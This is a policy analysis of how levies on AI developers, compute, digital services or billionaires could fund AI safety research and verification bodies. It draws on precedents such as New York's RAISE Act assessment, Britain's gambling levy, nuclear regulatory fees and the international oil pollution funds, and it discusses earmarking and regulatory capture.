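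Some countries have introduced digital services taxes on their own, taking a percentage of a company's local revenue from activities such as online advertising. Since 2019 France has charged 3 percent to companies with more than €25 million of such revenue in France and €750 million worldwide. A company that earns €1 billion from French advertisers pays €30 million, even if it makes a loss. Britain's 2 percent tax raised about £800 million in 2024/25. That is roughly $1 billion, the middle reference sum for AI safety, but the money goes into the general budget.

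An opinion article in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, argues that such taxes suit AI because many AI companies have yet to make a taxable profit. It says more than 20 countries have introduced or are considering them. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues favour would work similarly, since AI companies would pay it where their customers are.

The American government has long regarded digital services taxes as discrimination against American companies. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 percent tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. India had abolished its tax on online advertising that April. France kept its digital services tax, and French lawmakers have proposed doubling it to 6 percent.

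On 26 June 2026, Trump threatened any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies with an immediate 100 percent tariff on its exports to the United States (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*, 2026). Earlier threats had targeted particular products, such as French wine, but this one covered all goods and would override existing trade deals (Jacobs, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs on any country imposing digital services taxes*, 2026). The EU had ratified one of those deals a day earlier. It refused to give way (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026).

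The threatened retaliation is out of proportion to the tax. If a country exports $50 billion of goods a year to the United States and would raise $1 billion from a digital services tax, losing even a tenth of those exports would cost its companies $5 billion in sales. Damluji suggests countries would be safer acting together, because punishing a hundred of them is much harder than punishing Kenya or Nigeria alone. If the United States retaliated against everyone, American consumers would have to pay much more for imports. But the first few countries to act would still be exposed while they waited for the rest.

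### The G20 and billionaires

Zucman proposed a minimum tax on billionaires to the G20's finance ministers in São Paulo in February 2024. Dawn's *Global wealth tax on ultra rich would raise up to 250bn* reported that June that Brazil, France, Spain and South Africa supported the idea and the United States opposed it.

The G20's finance ministers issued a declaration on tax cooperation in Rio de Janeiro in July, and the G20's leaders repeated its main promise in November. The promise was to "seek to engage cooperatively" to ensure that the very rich are effectively taxed, with "full respect to tax sovereignty". This was the first time the G20 had agreed on such a goal. The declaration set no rate, wealth threshold or deadline, so a government could honour it without changing its taxes.

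In July 2025, at a UN development finance conference in Seville, Spain and Brazil launched a coalition of countries that want to tax the very rich. It is meant to help governments share data on large fortunes and learn from each other's tax laws. This could make a national tax easier to design, but a billionaire can still avoid the tax by moving abroad, because members don't promise to collect what another country loses. The coalition also doesn't include the United States, which chairs the G20 in 2026.

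### The UN tax convention

African countries, led by Nigeria, argued that rich countries dominated the OECD's tax work and persuaded the UN General Assembly to begin negotiating a tax convention open to every country. Only eight countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, voted against the terms of the negotiations. Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations* reported that the United States left the talks in February 2025. According to Bajpai, the United States has said it intends to reject whatever the others agree.

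By September 2026, negotiators had published drafts of three binding agreements, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026). These are the UN tax convention and separate protocols on taxing cross-border services and resolving disputes. The sixth round of talks opened in Nairobi on 30 November and was due to end on 10 December. Three more rounds will follow in 2027 before the texts go to the General Assembly that September.

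Article 6 of the convention covers taxes on very rich people. Delegates at the February 2026 round largely agreed that governments should tax them better, according to IPS Journal's *It’s time to settle up*, but the details are harder to agree on. National Herald's *Fossil fuel firms may face global climate tax under proposed UN framework* reported that negotiators had already removed a proposed global register of assets from the draft. The register would have made it much easier to find fortunes split between several countries.

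*UN tax convention* (2025), a live page by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, describes the Nairobi debate on the article. Malaysia opposed both global wealth taxes and a common definition of who counts as very rich. Indonesia suggested shared criteria, with each country choosing its own threshold. Norway asked what "effective taxation" meant. Norway, France and Switzerland worried that new information-sharing rules would duplicate existing ones. Sierra Leone complained that the article "ensures effective discussion about taxation" and wanted to replace the word "explore" with "adopt, develop and implement".

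Sierra Leone's criticism is fair, because a country can explore a tax and reject it, and billionaires can then move there. However, a framework convention can grow stronger. The UN's 1992 climate convention contained few firm obligations, but it created a permanent organisation and regular meetings that produced the Paris Agreement in 2015. Damluji hopes for something similar on tax. If it took that long, a UN minimum tax on billionaires would come too late to fund AI safety research this decade.

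Even a strong convention would bind only the countries that join it. By Damluji's figures, a 2 percent tax on billionaires would lose as much as a third of its revenue without the United States, though the rest would still be far more than AI safety needs. But campaigners already want such taxes to fund other causes. Greenpeace, for example, wants taxes on extreme wealth and pollution to help raise as much as $1 trillion a year for climate action.

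### What the successes had in common

Bank-data exchange and the minimum corporate tax made it costly to stay out. A bank that refused to report its American customers faced a 30 percent tax on its American income. If a haven refused to tax multinationals at 15 percent, other governments would collect the difference. The Savings Directive had no comparable penalty for Panama, and the Seville coalition has no penalty for countries that stay out. The two successful systems could also start without unanimous consent, whereas one veto was enough to stop the EU's financial transactions tax, and the treaty on digital companies couldn't take effect without the US Senate's approval.

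The United States was decisive in both cases. It forced banks to disclose their records, and when it turned against the minimum tax, it won an exemption for its own companies within a year. Of the taxes described here, only a few national ones have survived sustained American opposition in full, and the United States has so far only made threats against those. A group of countries can still achieve a lot without the United States, as the 65 that went ahead with the minimum tax have shown, but it has to expect retaliation if American companies pay much of the tax.

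Both systems also rely on existing records. Banks keep records of their customers' balances, and multinationals have audited accounts. A charge on chips or data-centre electricity could also use existing records, but a tax on shares in private AI companies often couldn't.

Every government that took part in these systems kept the tax it collected. Germany, for example, could keep any tax it collected after learning about an account in Singapore, so joining could pay for itself. To fund an AI verification body, governments would have to give away some of the tax they collected. The incentives that led Bermuda to tax multinationals would help with collection, but they wouldn't give governments a reason to hand over the body's share.

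## Have levies paid for safety or international bodies before?

Governments have sometimes used levies to fund a regulator or an international body. From 1 January 2027, New York State's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will make the largest AI developers pay for the state office that oversees them.

### New York's charge on AI developers

The text of the law, published by the New York State Senate, applies the charge to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The model must also be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that a company based elsewhere can therefore owe the charge. A company that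 moved its offices or data centres out of the state would still owe it if it kept its customers there. A company making a loss can owe it too, because the threshold is based on revenue, not profit. The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have to register.

The charge is a regulatory assessment. The state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) adds up the cost of administering the act, including indirect costs, and divides the total among the developers in "pro rata shares". The law doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. DFS does not seem to have published a formula by late November 2026, though it has written them before to charge banks, insurers and cryptocurrency firms for their supervision.

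The choice of formula could greatly change what smaller developers owe. The state budget sets aside $10.4 million to carry out the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. Congress gives CAISI about the same amount each year. If DFS recovered the full $10.4 million in equal shares from ten developers with combined revenue of $1 trillion, each would owe $1.04 million. If the shares were proportional to revenue, a developer with $1 billion of revenue would owe $10,400. Even the equal share would be only about 0.1 percent of that developer's revenue.

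The financial penalties for not paying are mild, but the law also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share, which is the greater threat. After a hearing, the state can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a registration statement or to correct a false one. For an unpaid assessment, it can demand "an amount equal to the assessments owed". The law firm Davis Polk thinks the daily fine also applies to late payment, but the wording of the law ties it only to the registration statement. If Davis Polk is right, a full year of late payment would add only $365,000 in fines. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million for other violations, such as failing to report a serious incident, but not for non-payment.

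DFS has created an oversight office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which will receive safety frameworks, incident reports and quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks. Spangler (2026) reported in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, that the first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, a compliance lawyer from an AI security company. More staff were due to join in the following months, according to the local radio station WRFA, but the state hasn't announced how many.

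The Trump administration may try to block these efforts. In December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states shouldn't dictate national policy. If judges struck down only part of the RAISE Act, the rest would remain in force, so New York could end up with an oversight office but no right to charge developers for it.

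The assessment pays for administering the law, which doesn't obviously include research. New York is relying on a donor for that. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton* reports that the center's $55 million comes from a $30 million gift from a group led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial-data company Bloomberg, and $25 million of capital from SUNY.

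Hochul launched the centre in November. According to ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026), it will bring together 80 experts and use the computers of Empire AI; this university consortium has about $340 million of public money and $160 million of private money. The researchers will examine, for instance, whether people can manipulate AI systems into producing dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). They will also help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit.

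If the centre had to pay 80 people itself, at the $300,000 each per year used for the hypothetical verification body, its $55 million would last a little over two years. Many of the 80 probably have university salaries already, but the centre also needs premises. *New AI Center proposed to be built on parking lot*, in the student newspaper Pipe Dream, describes plans for a five-storey building, with an old office block as temporary quarters. A yearly levy would suit the centre better than a single gift. If DIGIT paid the centre to review frameworks, DFS could arguably count that as a cost of administering the act and pass it on to developers. Basic research on how to control AI systems would be much harder to count that way.

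### Britain's gambling levy

Britain's gambling companies used to fund research on gambling harm through donations whose size they chose. Their licences required them to donate to research, prevention or treatment but set no minimum, and some gave as little as £1. The charity GambleAware, which received most of the money, had an income of roughly £50 million a year in the system's last years, much of it from a few of the largest companies.

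In 2005, Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a compulsory levy on gambling companies. Governments left the power unused for nearly twenty years while the industry promised to give more. The levy began in April 2025. Companies now pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings, and most online gambling is charged the highest rate. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year.

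By law, a fifth of the money goes to research, half to treatment and the rest to prevention. The national research funder, UK Research and Innovation, distributes the research share. An online casino that keeps £100 million of its customers' stakes pays £1.1 million, of which £220,000 funds research.

This is the closest national example to an earmark for AI safety research, because the payers' own products create the problem that the researchers study. The levy raised £100 million, but total funding only about doubled, from £50 million, because voluntary donations largely stopped. GambleAware closed in 2026, and charities that depended on it had to apply to public bodies that were still setting up their grant programmes. An AI levy might similarly cause some donors and companies to stop giving, so a government should subtract what they give now when it estimates how much the levy will add.

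### Fees on online platforms

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces rules on how social networks, search engines and other websites protect their users. Its online safety work costs somewhat under £100 million a year, and the Online Safety Act 2023 requires the companies it regulates to cover this. A company pays if its regulated services earn at least £250 million a year worldwide, unless it earns less than £10 million of that in Britain. Every payer is charged the same rate:

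rate = Ofcom's costs / the payers' total worldwide revenue

If the costs are £90 million and the payers have combined revenue of £360 billion, the rate is 0.025 percent, and a company with £40 billion of revenue pays £10 million. Ofcom's early estimate of the rate was between 0.02 and 0.03 percent.

Basing the levy on worldwide revenue stops a company from shrinking its bill by recording British sales in Ireland. But a mostly American company would then pay on money it earned from Americans, which could easily annoy a US government that already threatens tariffs over digital services taxes.

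Ofcom had to hire staff and write rules for several years before it could charge online companies, starting in 2026/27. Until then, the government let it fund this work by keeping some of the fees it collects for radio frequency licences, and Ofcom will later recover that spending from the companies. A new AI safety body would need similar start-up money, because a regulator can't divide its costs among companies until it has worked out who they are.

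The European Commission charges a similar fee under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The fee applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year the Commission estimates what it will cost to supervise them and divides the total among them, mainly by number of users. It charged about €45 million for 2023 and €58 million for 2024.

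No company has to pay more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit. Suppose the total is €50 million and a platform has a tenth of the users, making its share €5 million. If its owner made €2 billion of profit, the cap reduces the bill to €1 million and the other companies have to cover the remaining €4 million. If its owner made a loss, it pays nothing, however many users it has. Amazon made a loss in 2022, so it owed nothing for the first year. The same cap in an AI levy would exempt some of the leading developers.

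Meta and TikTok challenged their bills for 2023, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled them on narrow grounds. The law required the Commission to set out its method for counting users through a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and national governments can block. The Commission had instead put the method in the decisions setting each company's bill. The court left the bills in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected this, so the companies got no immediate refund.

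This is a warning for New York, which has also left the most contentious part of its charge undefined. The RAISE Act allows DIGIT to make regulations. DFS would be wise to publish a formula as a formal rule before sending the first invoices, because companies with large legal departments will look for procedural mistakes even when the sums are small.

### American nuclear fees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has depended on fees from the industry for decades. They cover about $800 million of its annual budget of a little over $900 million. Its two main charges are a little over $300 for each hour its staff spend on a company's application or inspections, and about $5 million a year from the owner of each operating reactor for general costs, such as writing rules. A design that takes 20,000 hours to review would cost the applicant more than $6 million.

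Companies pay because they can't run a reactor without a licence. But the fee per reactor rises when the industry shrinks. If 100 reactors share $500 million of general costs, the fee for each is $5 million. If ten close and the costs stay the same, the fee for each of the other 90 rises to almost $5.6 million, which makes another closure slightly more likely. More than ten American reactors closed between 2012 and 2022, and a 2019 law capped the yearly fee.

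The hourly charge also meant that small companies with new reactor designs had to pay millions of dollars for reviews years before they could sell anything. In 2024 Congress passed a law that cut the hourly rate for advanced designs by about half. An AI regulator that charged by the hour for testing models might face similar complaints from start-ups. It would also have a reason to hurry its tests of the most dangerous models, since those would produce the largest bills and the strongest objections.

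Charges like these have good legal support in the United States. In 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld fees that paid for pipeline safety regulation, over a pipeline company's objection that Congress had given the executive its power to tax. In 2025 the court rejected a similar challenge to a charge on telephone companies that subsidises service in poor and rural areas. These rulings would help a federal AI assessment more than New York's, which may face the argument that federal law overrides it.

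### The coal and steel levy

The strongest international precedent is the European Coal and Steel Community, a predecessor of the European Union. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded it in 1951, in part because France wanted some assurance that Germany wouldn't use its coal mines and steelworks to rearm. The six governments gave a new body, the High Authority, control over both industries and the power to tax them.

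The High Authority collected a levy from coal and steel producers without involving national treasuries. It could set the rate at up to 1 percent of the average value of their output, but needed two thirds of the member governments to agree to anything higher. It could also add a surcharge for late payment. In 1953 the rate reached 0.9 percent, which brought in roughly $50 million a year.

The money paid for the High Authority's staff, guarantees for its loans, help for workers who lost their jobs, and research, some of it on mine safety and the lung diseases miners get from dust. So six governments once gave an international body its own tax, partly to control a dangerous technology and partly to make it safer for the people who worked with it.

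They did this under unusual conditions, though. The war had ended six years earlier, the United States strongly supported the plan, and all six countries expected to gain from free trade in coal and steel. The levy also didn't keep growing, because the two industries declined. The rate fell to about 0.3 percent for much of the Community's life and to zero in 1998, four years before the treaty expired.

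The European Coal and Steel Community built up reserves, which passed in 2002 to a fund that still uses its assets to pay for coal and steel research. A similar reserve would let AI safety researchers save early revenue from a compute charge for years when the charge raised less.

### Oil spills

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of oil. Governments responded with treaties on who should pay for such spills. The shipowner's insurer pays first, up to a limit. If the damage is greater, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay the rest, up to a total of about $275 million for one spill under the main treaty. Some countries have joined an extra fund that raises this limit.

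The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year in a member country, and each contributes in proportion to the amount it receives. If the main fund needs £30 million and contributors received 1.5 billion tonnes, the charge is 2 pence a tonne, and a refinery that imported 10 million tonnes pays £200,000. In a quiet year the funds need only a few million pounds to run their office and settle small claims, but after a major spill they may need tens of millions.

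National governments report how much oil each company received, and the funds bill the companies directly. The reports are the weak point, because a government that doesn't send one protects its companies from the bill, at least for a while. Some governments have failed to report for years. The main fund can withhold compensation from such a government's own agencies until the government reports, while still paying claimants such as fishermen and hotel owners.

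This system would translate fairly well to AI hardware. States could report which companies received more than a certain number of AI chips, and a verification body could bill those companies per chip. The body would need the reports for its inspections anyway. However, a government that wanted to hide a data centre would have a much stronger reason to file an incomplete report than one that wanted to save an oil company a few thousand pounds. The verification body would also have no compensation to withhold from countries that don't report, though it might block chip exports to them instead.

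The international oil funds have also managed without the United States, which never joined them and has its own fund, financed mainly by a tax of 9 cents on each barrel of oil. More than 100 other countries did join. This works mainly because oil delivered to Rotterdam is easy to charge for there, whatever the United States does. An AI levy without the United States would miss a far larger share of its base than the oil funds do.

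### Air tickets and patents

In 2006 France began charging passengers a "solidarity levy" on flights from its airports. The original rates were €1 for an economy ticket within Europe and €4 for a longer flight, and ten times as much in business and first class. Airlines collected the levy with the ticket price. Most of the revenue went to Unitaid, an organisation that France, Brazil, Chile, Norway and Britain founded that year to lower the price of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria medicines in poor countries.

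The French levy has raised roughly €200 million in a good year. It didn't noticeably reduce passenger numbers, because someone who wants to fly from Paris can't easily leave from somewhere else to save €1. It also exempted connecting passengers, who could have changed planes at another airport.

The levy's supporters hoped that dozens of countries would adopt it, but only about ten did, mostly countries with little air traffic. Norway and Britain paid Unitaid mainly from their ordinary budgets. Unitaid therefore relied on France for more than half of its money for many years. French politicians decided how to use the French levy, and when they raised its rates sharply in 2025, the extra money went to the general budget.

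Unitaid shows that a few countries can start a levy for a global purpose without waiting for everyone else, but also that the others may leave one country paying most of the cost for a long time. A small AI safety levy in Britain or the EU could begin the same way, and might have the same trouble getting other countries to adopt one.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva, has a much more secure income. An inventor who wants patents in several countries can first send WIPO one international application instead of applying separately to each national office. The basic fee is 1,330 Swiss francs, and inventors file more than 250,000 applications a year. Together, these fees and those for registering trademarks and designs bring in roughly 450 million francs a year. Member governments contribute only about 4 percent of WIPO's income.

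The arms-control inspectorates depend on assessed contributions, the shares of the budget that member states must pay, so a large member can hurt them badly by paying late. Late contributions pose little risk to WIPO. Its fees also bring in more than it costs to process applications, and it spends part of the surplus on other work, such as helping poor countries run patent offices. This is the model's most promising feature for AI safety research, because fees for one service can fund other work.

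An AI verification body could earn money this way if it sold something developers wanted. Suppose 40 countries agreed that a model with the body's certificate could be sold in all of them without further tests. A single application would then save a developer a lot of time and money. If the body certified 100 models a year at $1 million each, it would raise $100 million, the smallest of the reference sums. The plan works only if the countries actually give up their own tests. It also makes the body dependent on its customers, which raises the serious question of whether such fees bias a regulator.

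### A charge on ships' emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, came close to adopting by far the largest levy of this kind. In April 2025 its environment committee approved the levy's design by 63 votes to 16. Ships above 5,000 gross tonnes would have to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy each year, or pay for emissions above two limits.

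Consider a ship that emits 100 tonnes in 2028 and is no cleaner than the average ship was in 2008. The easier limit requires a cut of 4 percent and the stricter one a cut of 17 percent. Its owner would pay $380 for each of the 4 tonnes above the easier limit and $100 for each of the 13 tonnes between the two:

4 × $380 + 13 × $100 = $2,820

That is about $28 for every tonne the ship emits. Estimated revenue is initially $10 billion to $15 billion a year. It would go to an IMO fund that rewards ships for using very clean fuels, supports research and helps poorer countries adapt.

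The design shared several strengths with the oil funds. Ships already have to report their fuel use, and a port can detain a ship without the right certificate. Many shipping companies supported it because they preferred one worldwide rule to differing regional ones, such as the EU's.

Before the October 2025 meeting that was supposed to adopt the charge, the US government threatened tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions against countries that voted for it. Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning the meeting for a year, and governments agreed by 57 votes to 49. Several governments that had supported the charge in April voted for the delay or abstained. No ship has paid anything, because even the original timetable applied only to emissions from 2028 onwards.

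The size of the charge must have been part of the reason. An oil exporter would find $10 billion a year worth a diplomatic fight, but hardly any country would threaten tariffs over the cost of the oil funds' office. A compute charge that raised $100 million for inspectors might likewise escape the attention that a $10 billion charge would certainly attract.

### What the lasting levies had in common

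The table compares the ten cases. The yields are approximate. The New York figure is the state's budget for carrying out the law, because nobody has paid an assessment yet.

| Levy | Base and rate | Yearly yield | What payers get in return | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE assessment | The office's costs, in "pro rata shares" | $10.4 million budget | Permission to operate frontier models in the state | No published formula, and a possible federal challenge |
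| UK gambling levy | 0.1–1.1% of stakes kept after winnings | £100 million | A licence | Twenty years' delay, and the loss of voluntary donations |
| Ofcom online safety fees | About 0.02–0.03% of worldwide revenue | Under £100 million | Nothing specific | Years of work before the first bill |
| EU platform fee | Mainly number of users, up to 0.05% of profit | €58 million for 2024 | Nothing specific | Loss-making companies exempt, and bills annulled in court |
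| US nuclear fees | About $5 million per reactor, plus over $300 an hour | $800 million | A licence | Higher fees as reactors closed |
| Coal and steel levy | Up to 1% of the value of production | $50 million in the 1950s | Access to a common market | Decline of both industries |
| Oil pollution funds | A charge per tonne of oil received | A few million to tens of millions of pounds | Shared cover for large spills | Missing government reports |
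| French air-ticket levy | €1–40 per ticket at first | €200 million | Nothing | Few countries followed |
| WIPO fees | 1,330 francs per patent application | 450 million francs | A quicker route to patents abroad | Income depends on filings |
| IMO emissions charge | $100 or $380 per tonne above the limits | $10–15 billion expected | Permission to keep trading | Adoption postponed under US pressure |

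The levies that lasted longest, on reactors, coal and steel, oil and patents, have been easy to collect. The coal and steel levy fell on a limited number of producers, and fewer than a hundred American reactors pay the yearly fee. But having few collectors matters more than having few payers. Millions of people pay the air-ticket levy, and it is collected through the airlines, which already take payment for each ticket.

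The lasting levies also use a base that is hard to dispute, such as the number of reactors a company runs or the tonnes of oil it unloads. Accountants might well disagree about how many people "use" a platform each month, which is where Meta and TikTok found the flaw in the EU's fee. By this standard, chips and electricity make a better base for an AI levy than tokens or the number of people who use a model.

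Most payers also get something they need. A reactor owner who doesn't pay can lose the right to generate power, and an inventor who doesn't pay gets no international application. The air-ticket levy is an exception, because passengers get nothing in return, and it has lasted twenty years. But it depended on one government's goodwill, and Unitaid couldn't make others join.

A charge on frontier developers could meet all three conditions if developers had to pay it to get permission to sell a model. New York has done roughly this. A wealth tax meets the conditions much less well. It has few payers, but private companies are hard to value, and a billionaire gets no licence or service in return. None of the lasting levies in the table is a tax on personal wealth.

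The precedents are also limited in size. There are plenty for raising $100 million a year, and the American nuclear fees raise nearly $1 billion. Only one of the ten, the shipping charge, was designed to raise $10 billion.

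## Would the money reach AI safety work, and would its recipients stay independent?

A levy reserved by law for AI safety can still add little to the total spent on it, because the government can cut its existing safety spending. Even if the money does arrive, recipients may become reluctant to upset whoever pays them.

### What earmarking is supposed to do

Buchanan (1963), in *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes*, made the classic argument for reserving taxes for particular services. Most taxes go into a general fund, so voters have to accept or reject public services as a bundle. Suppose a voter would choose to pay $16 for fire protection and $24 for police if each had a separate tax. If the city instead splits every tax dollar equally between them, he might settle for a bundle costing about $45, which buys more fire protection than he wants and less policing.

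Similarly, someone who would happily pay a few dollars a year for AI model testing can't vote for that without also voting for the rest of the budget. But bundling also protects spending that few voters would think to choose, which may well include current AI safety budgets.

Supporters of earmarking also argue that people who distrust politicians may accept a tax if the law specifies where the money goes, and that the recipient doesn't have to defend its budget every year. Alabama earmarks most of its tax revenue, and the head of a policy research group there warned in an article carried by ITEP, an American tax-policy institute, that unprotected money is liable to be taken away. The principle that whoever creates a risk should pay also supports earmarking a charge on AI developers, though not a tax on billionaires in general.

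The main drawback is that revenue depends on the tax base instead of the need. When chip sales slump, a fund financed by a chip tax shrinks too, though the models already in use are as dangerous as before. If sales double, the fund may have more money than good projects, and the government can't move the surplus to something more urgent. *Earmarked Taxation* (1999) uses an economic model to suggest that a parliament seeking votes is more inclined to earmark than one trying to maximise welfare, and that this leads to inefficiently high costs.

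### How a billion dollars becomes 300 million

What a levy really adds is

extra spending = levy − public money withdrawn − private money withdrawn

Suppose that in five years, without a levy, a government would spend $600 million a year of ordinary revenue on AI safety, and donors and companies would spend another $300 million. Now suppose a levy raises $1 billion a year for this work. The treasury cuts its own contribution to $100 million, and donors and companies, who think the problem is solved, cut theirs to $100 million as well. Total spending is then $1.2 billion a year, only $300 million more than it would have been without the levy.

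A treasury couldn't do this today, because the British and American institutes together cost only a little over $100 million. The loss would come later, when ministers turned down increases they would otherwise have approved, and it wouldn't appear in any accounts. A government could also relabel existing computer security grants as AI safety and charge them to the fund.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In *Dedicating Tax Revenue*, Crowley and Hoffer (2012) studied taxes reserved for education, highways or local governments in 49 American states in 1988, 1993 and 2005. Of 15 earmarks, eight had no detectable effect on the spending they were meant to support, five were associated with higher spending and two with lower. Each dollar of general sales tax reserved for education was associated with 73 cents of extra spending on things other than education.

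These figures may be unreliable. Crowley and Hoffer were testing whether politicians use earmarks to disguise the growth of government, and they had only 146 observations. They found that each dollar of alcohol tax reserved for education was associated with about $15 more in education spending, and it is hard to believe that the earmark caused so large a difference. States that earmark a given tax probably differ from other states in ways the comparison doesn't capture.

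Earlier studies that Crowley and Hoffer reviewed are more encouraging. When governments receive grants from a higher level of government, 30 to 70 cents of each dollar usually stays with the intended purpose, with a median of about 45 cents. For lottery money reserved for schools, the range was 60 to 80 cents. At those rates, a billion-dollar levy would add $300 million to $800 million, so the worked example is at the pessimistic end.

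Earmarking also matters more for AI safety than for schools. In Crowley and Hoffer's data, a dollar of state revenue with no earmark was still associated with about 30 cents of extra education spending, because education is such a large part of state budgets. The US government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, of which about $10 million goes to CAISI, its office for testing AI models. If Congress divided an extra $1 billion among all programs in proportion to their current funding, CAISI would get about $1,400.

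Even when a government promises a specific tax's revenue to a cause, the money can take time to get there. *The broken bridge of public finance* describes earmarking as often a "smokescreen" for moving money elsewhere, and uses taxes on sugary drinks as its main example. Philadelphia had promised the revenue from its drinks tax to pre-schools, community schools and parks. In March 2018, over a year after the tax began, the city controller reported that most of the revenue was still in the general fund, partly because the city was waiting for a lawsuit to end.

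Without any legal earmark, the results can be much worse. In 1998 American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $200 billion over 25 years, which the states were free to spend as they liked. In 2001 the average state put about 6 percent of its payment into tobacco control.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may collect fees from drug companies only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a floor, set at the 1997 level and adjusted upwards since. The floor has stopped Congress from simply replacing ordinary funding with fees, but fees supplied most of the later growth in funding and now pay for about two thirds of the FDA's work on drugs. A similar floor for AI safety would start very low, so it would do little unless the law also made it rise, for instance by requiring one dollar of ordinary funding for every four from the levy.

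### Competing with cash, jobs and electricity bills

AI safety work will get the money only if the law provides for it, and most voters would spend an AI tax on other things. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 1,000 adults could choose any number of seven policies, none of which was funding safety research. The most popular, at 39.9 percent, was taxing AI companies and data centres and paying the money out to everyone, followed by free retraining at 37.3 percent.

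AI safety work wasn't among the uses that Data for Progress reported for an AI tax. The group found 74 percent support for a tax that funded job training, the same for job creation, 70 percent for unemployment insurance and 59 percent for a universal basic income. Ramzanali cites another poll in which 69 percent of working-class voters wanted to tax large corporations that replace workers with AI and use the money to support workers.

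Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that cash payments from a tax on AI profits ranked first in nearly every group. The youngest adults leaned towards other uses, including public ownership, retraining and investment in AI safety.

People are much keener on safety when asked about rules. In a Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and only 9 percent preferred faster development. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86 percent of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Its respondents agreed or disagreed with statements, a format that tends to inflate agreement, but Gallup also found strong support for safety rules. Neither survey covered who should pay. Since someone has to check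 that an off switch works, campaigners would probably do better to present a levy as a way to pay for enforcing a popular rule than as a research budget.

The AI companies' own proposals follow the same division. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants AI models to go through testing and audits like those for aircraft, but discusses taxes on "relevant companies" as a way to pay for a basic income.

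Other groups competing for the revenue can also point to more visible losses. Faivre and Cen note that a utility in Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of data centres. Legislators can show voters that their bills have fallen, but can't show them an AI accident that was prevented. The competing claims on a billionaire tax are even older and better organised. A health-care union was behind California's, and climate campaigners have wanted a global one for years.

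AI safety's low cost would help its supporters get money from a large dividend scheme. A billion dollars shared among all Americans would be about $3 each, so hardly anyone would notice if it went to safety instead. Supporters would have a harder time getting that much from a small tax. If an electricity tax raised $1.76 billion, giving a billion to safety would leave less than half for the other claimants.

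### When the payer is also the subject

A safety body that receives a fixed share of a compute charge earns more when companies use more compute. Suppose a 0.2 percent charge on $500 billion of computing gives it $1 billion a year. If its scientists conclude that the world should cut computing by a fifth, following their advice would cost the body $200 million a year. They might give the advice anyway, but their managers would have a financial reason to delay it by asking for another study.

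American states got into this position with tobacco. The payments they receive under the 1998 settlement depend on cigarette sales, and some states had already borrowed against them. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict on "light" cigarettes. The company said this might stop it from making its next payment to the states. More than 30 states and territories, which had sued the company a few years earlier, then asked the court to reduce the bond.

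A wealth tax creates a weaker version of the problem. Its yield would rise with the share prices of AI companies, but also with those of retailers and mining companies, and a $1 billion safety budget would be such a small part of the yield that the safety body could ignore the stock market. A regulatory assessment avoids the problem because the charge per company rises if the industry shrinks, but it makes the inspected companies pay their inspectors.

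The FDA is the best-studied case of this. Since 1992, drug companies have paid it a fee, now more than $4 million, with each application to sell a new drug. They pay whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the agency loses no money from a single rejection. The industry has influence because the law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates goals with the companies, such as deciding nine in ten standard applications within ten months. For the first decade, the agency also couldn't use the fees to watch for side effects once a drug was on sale.

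Reviews became much faster, and several studies found that patients benefited. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, compared with at most 56,000 lost to drugs that the FDA approved and later found unsafe. The US Government Accountability Office found that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from about 3.1 percent before the fees to 3.5 percent after.

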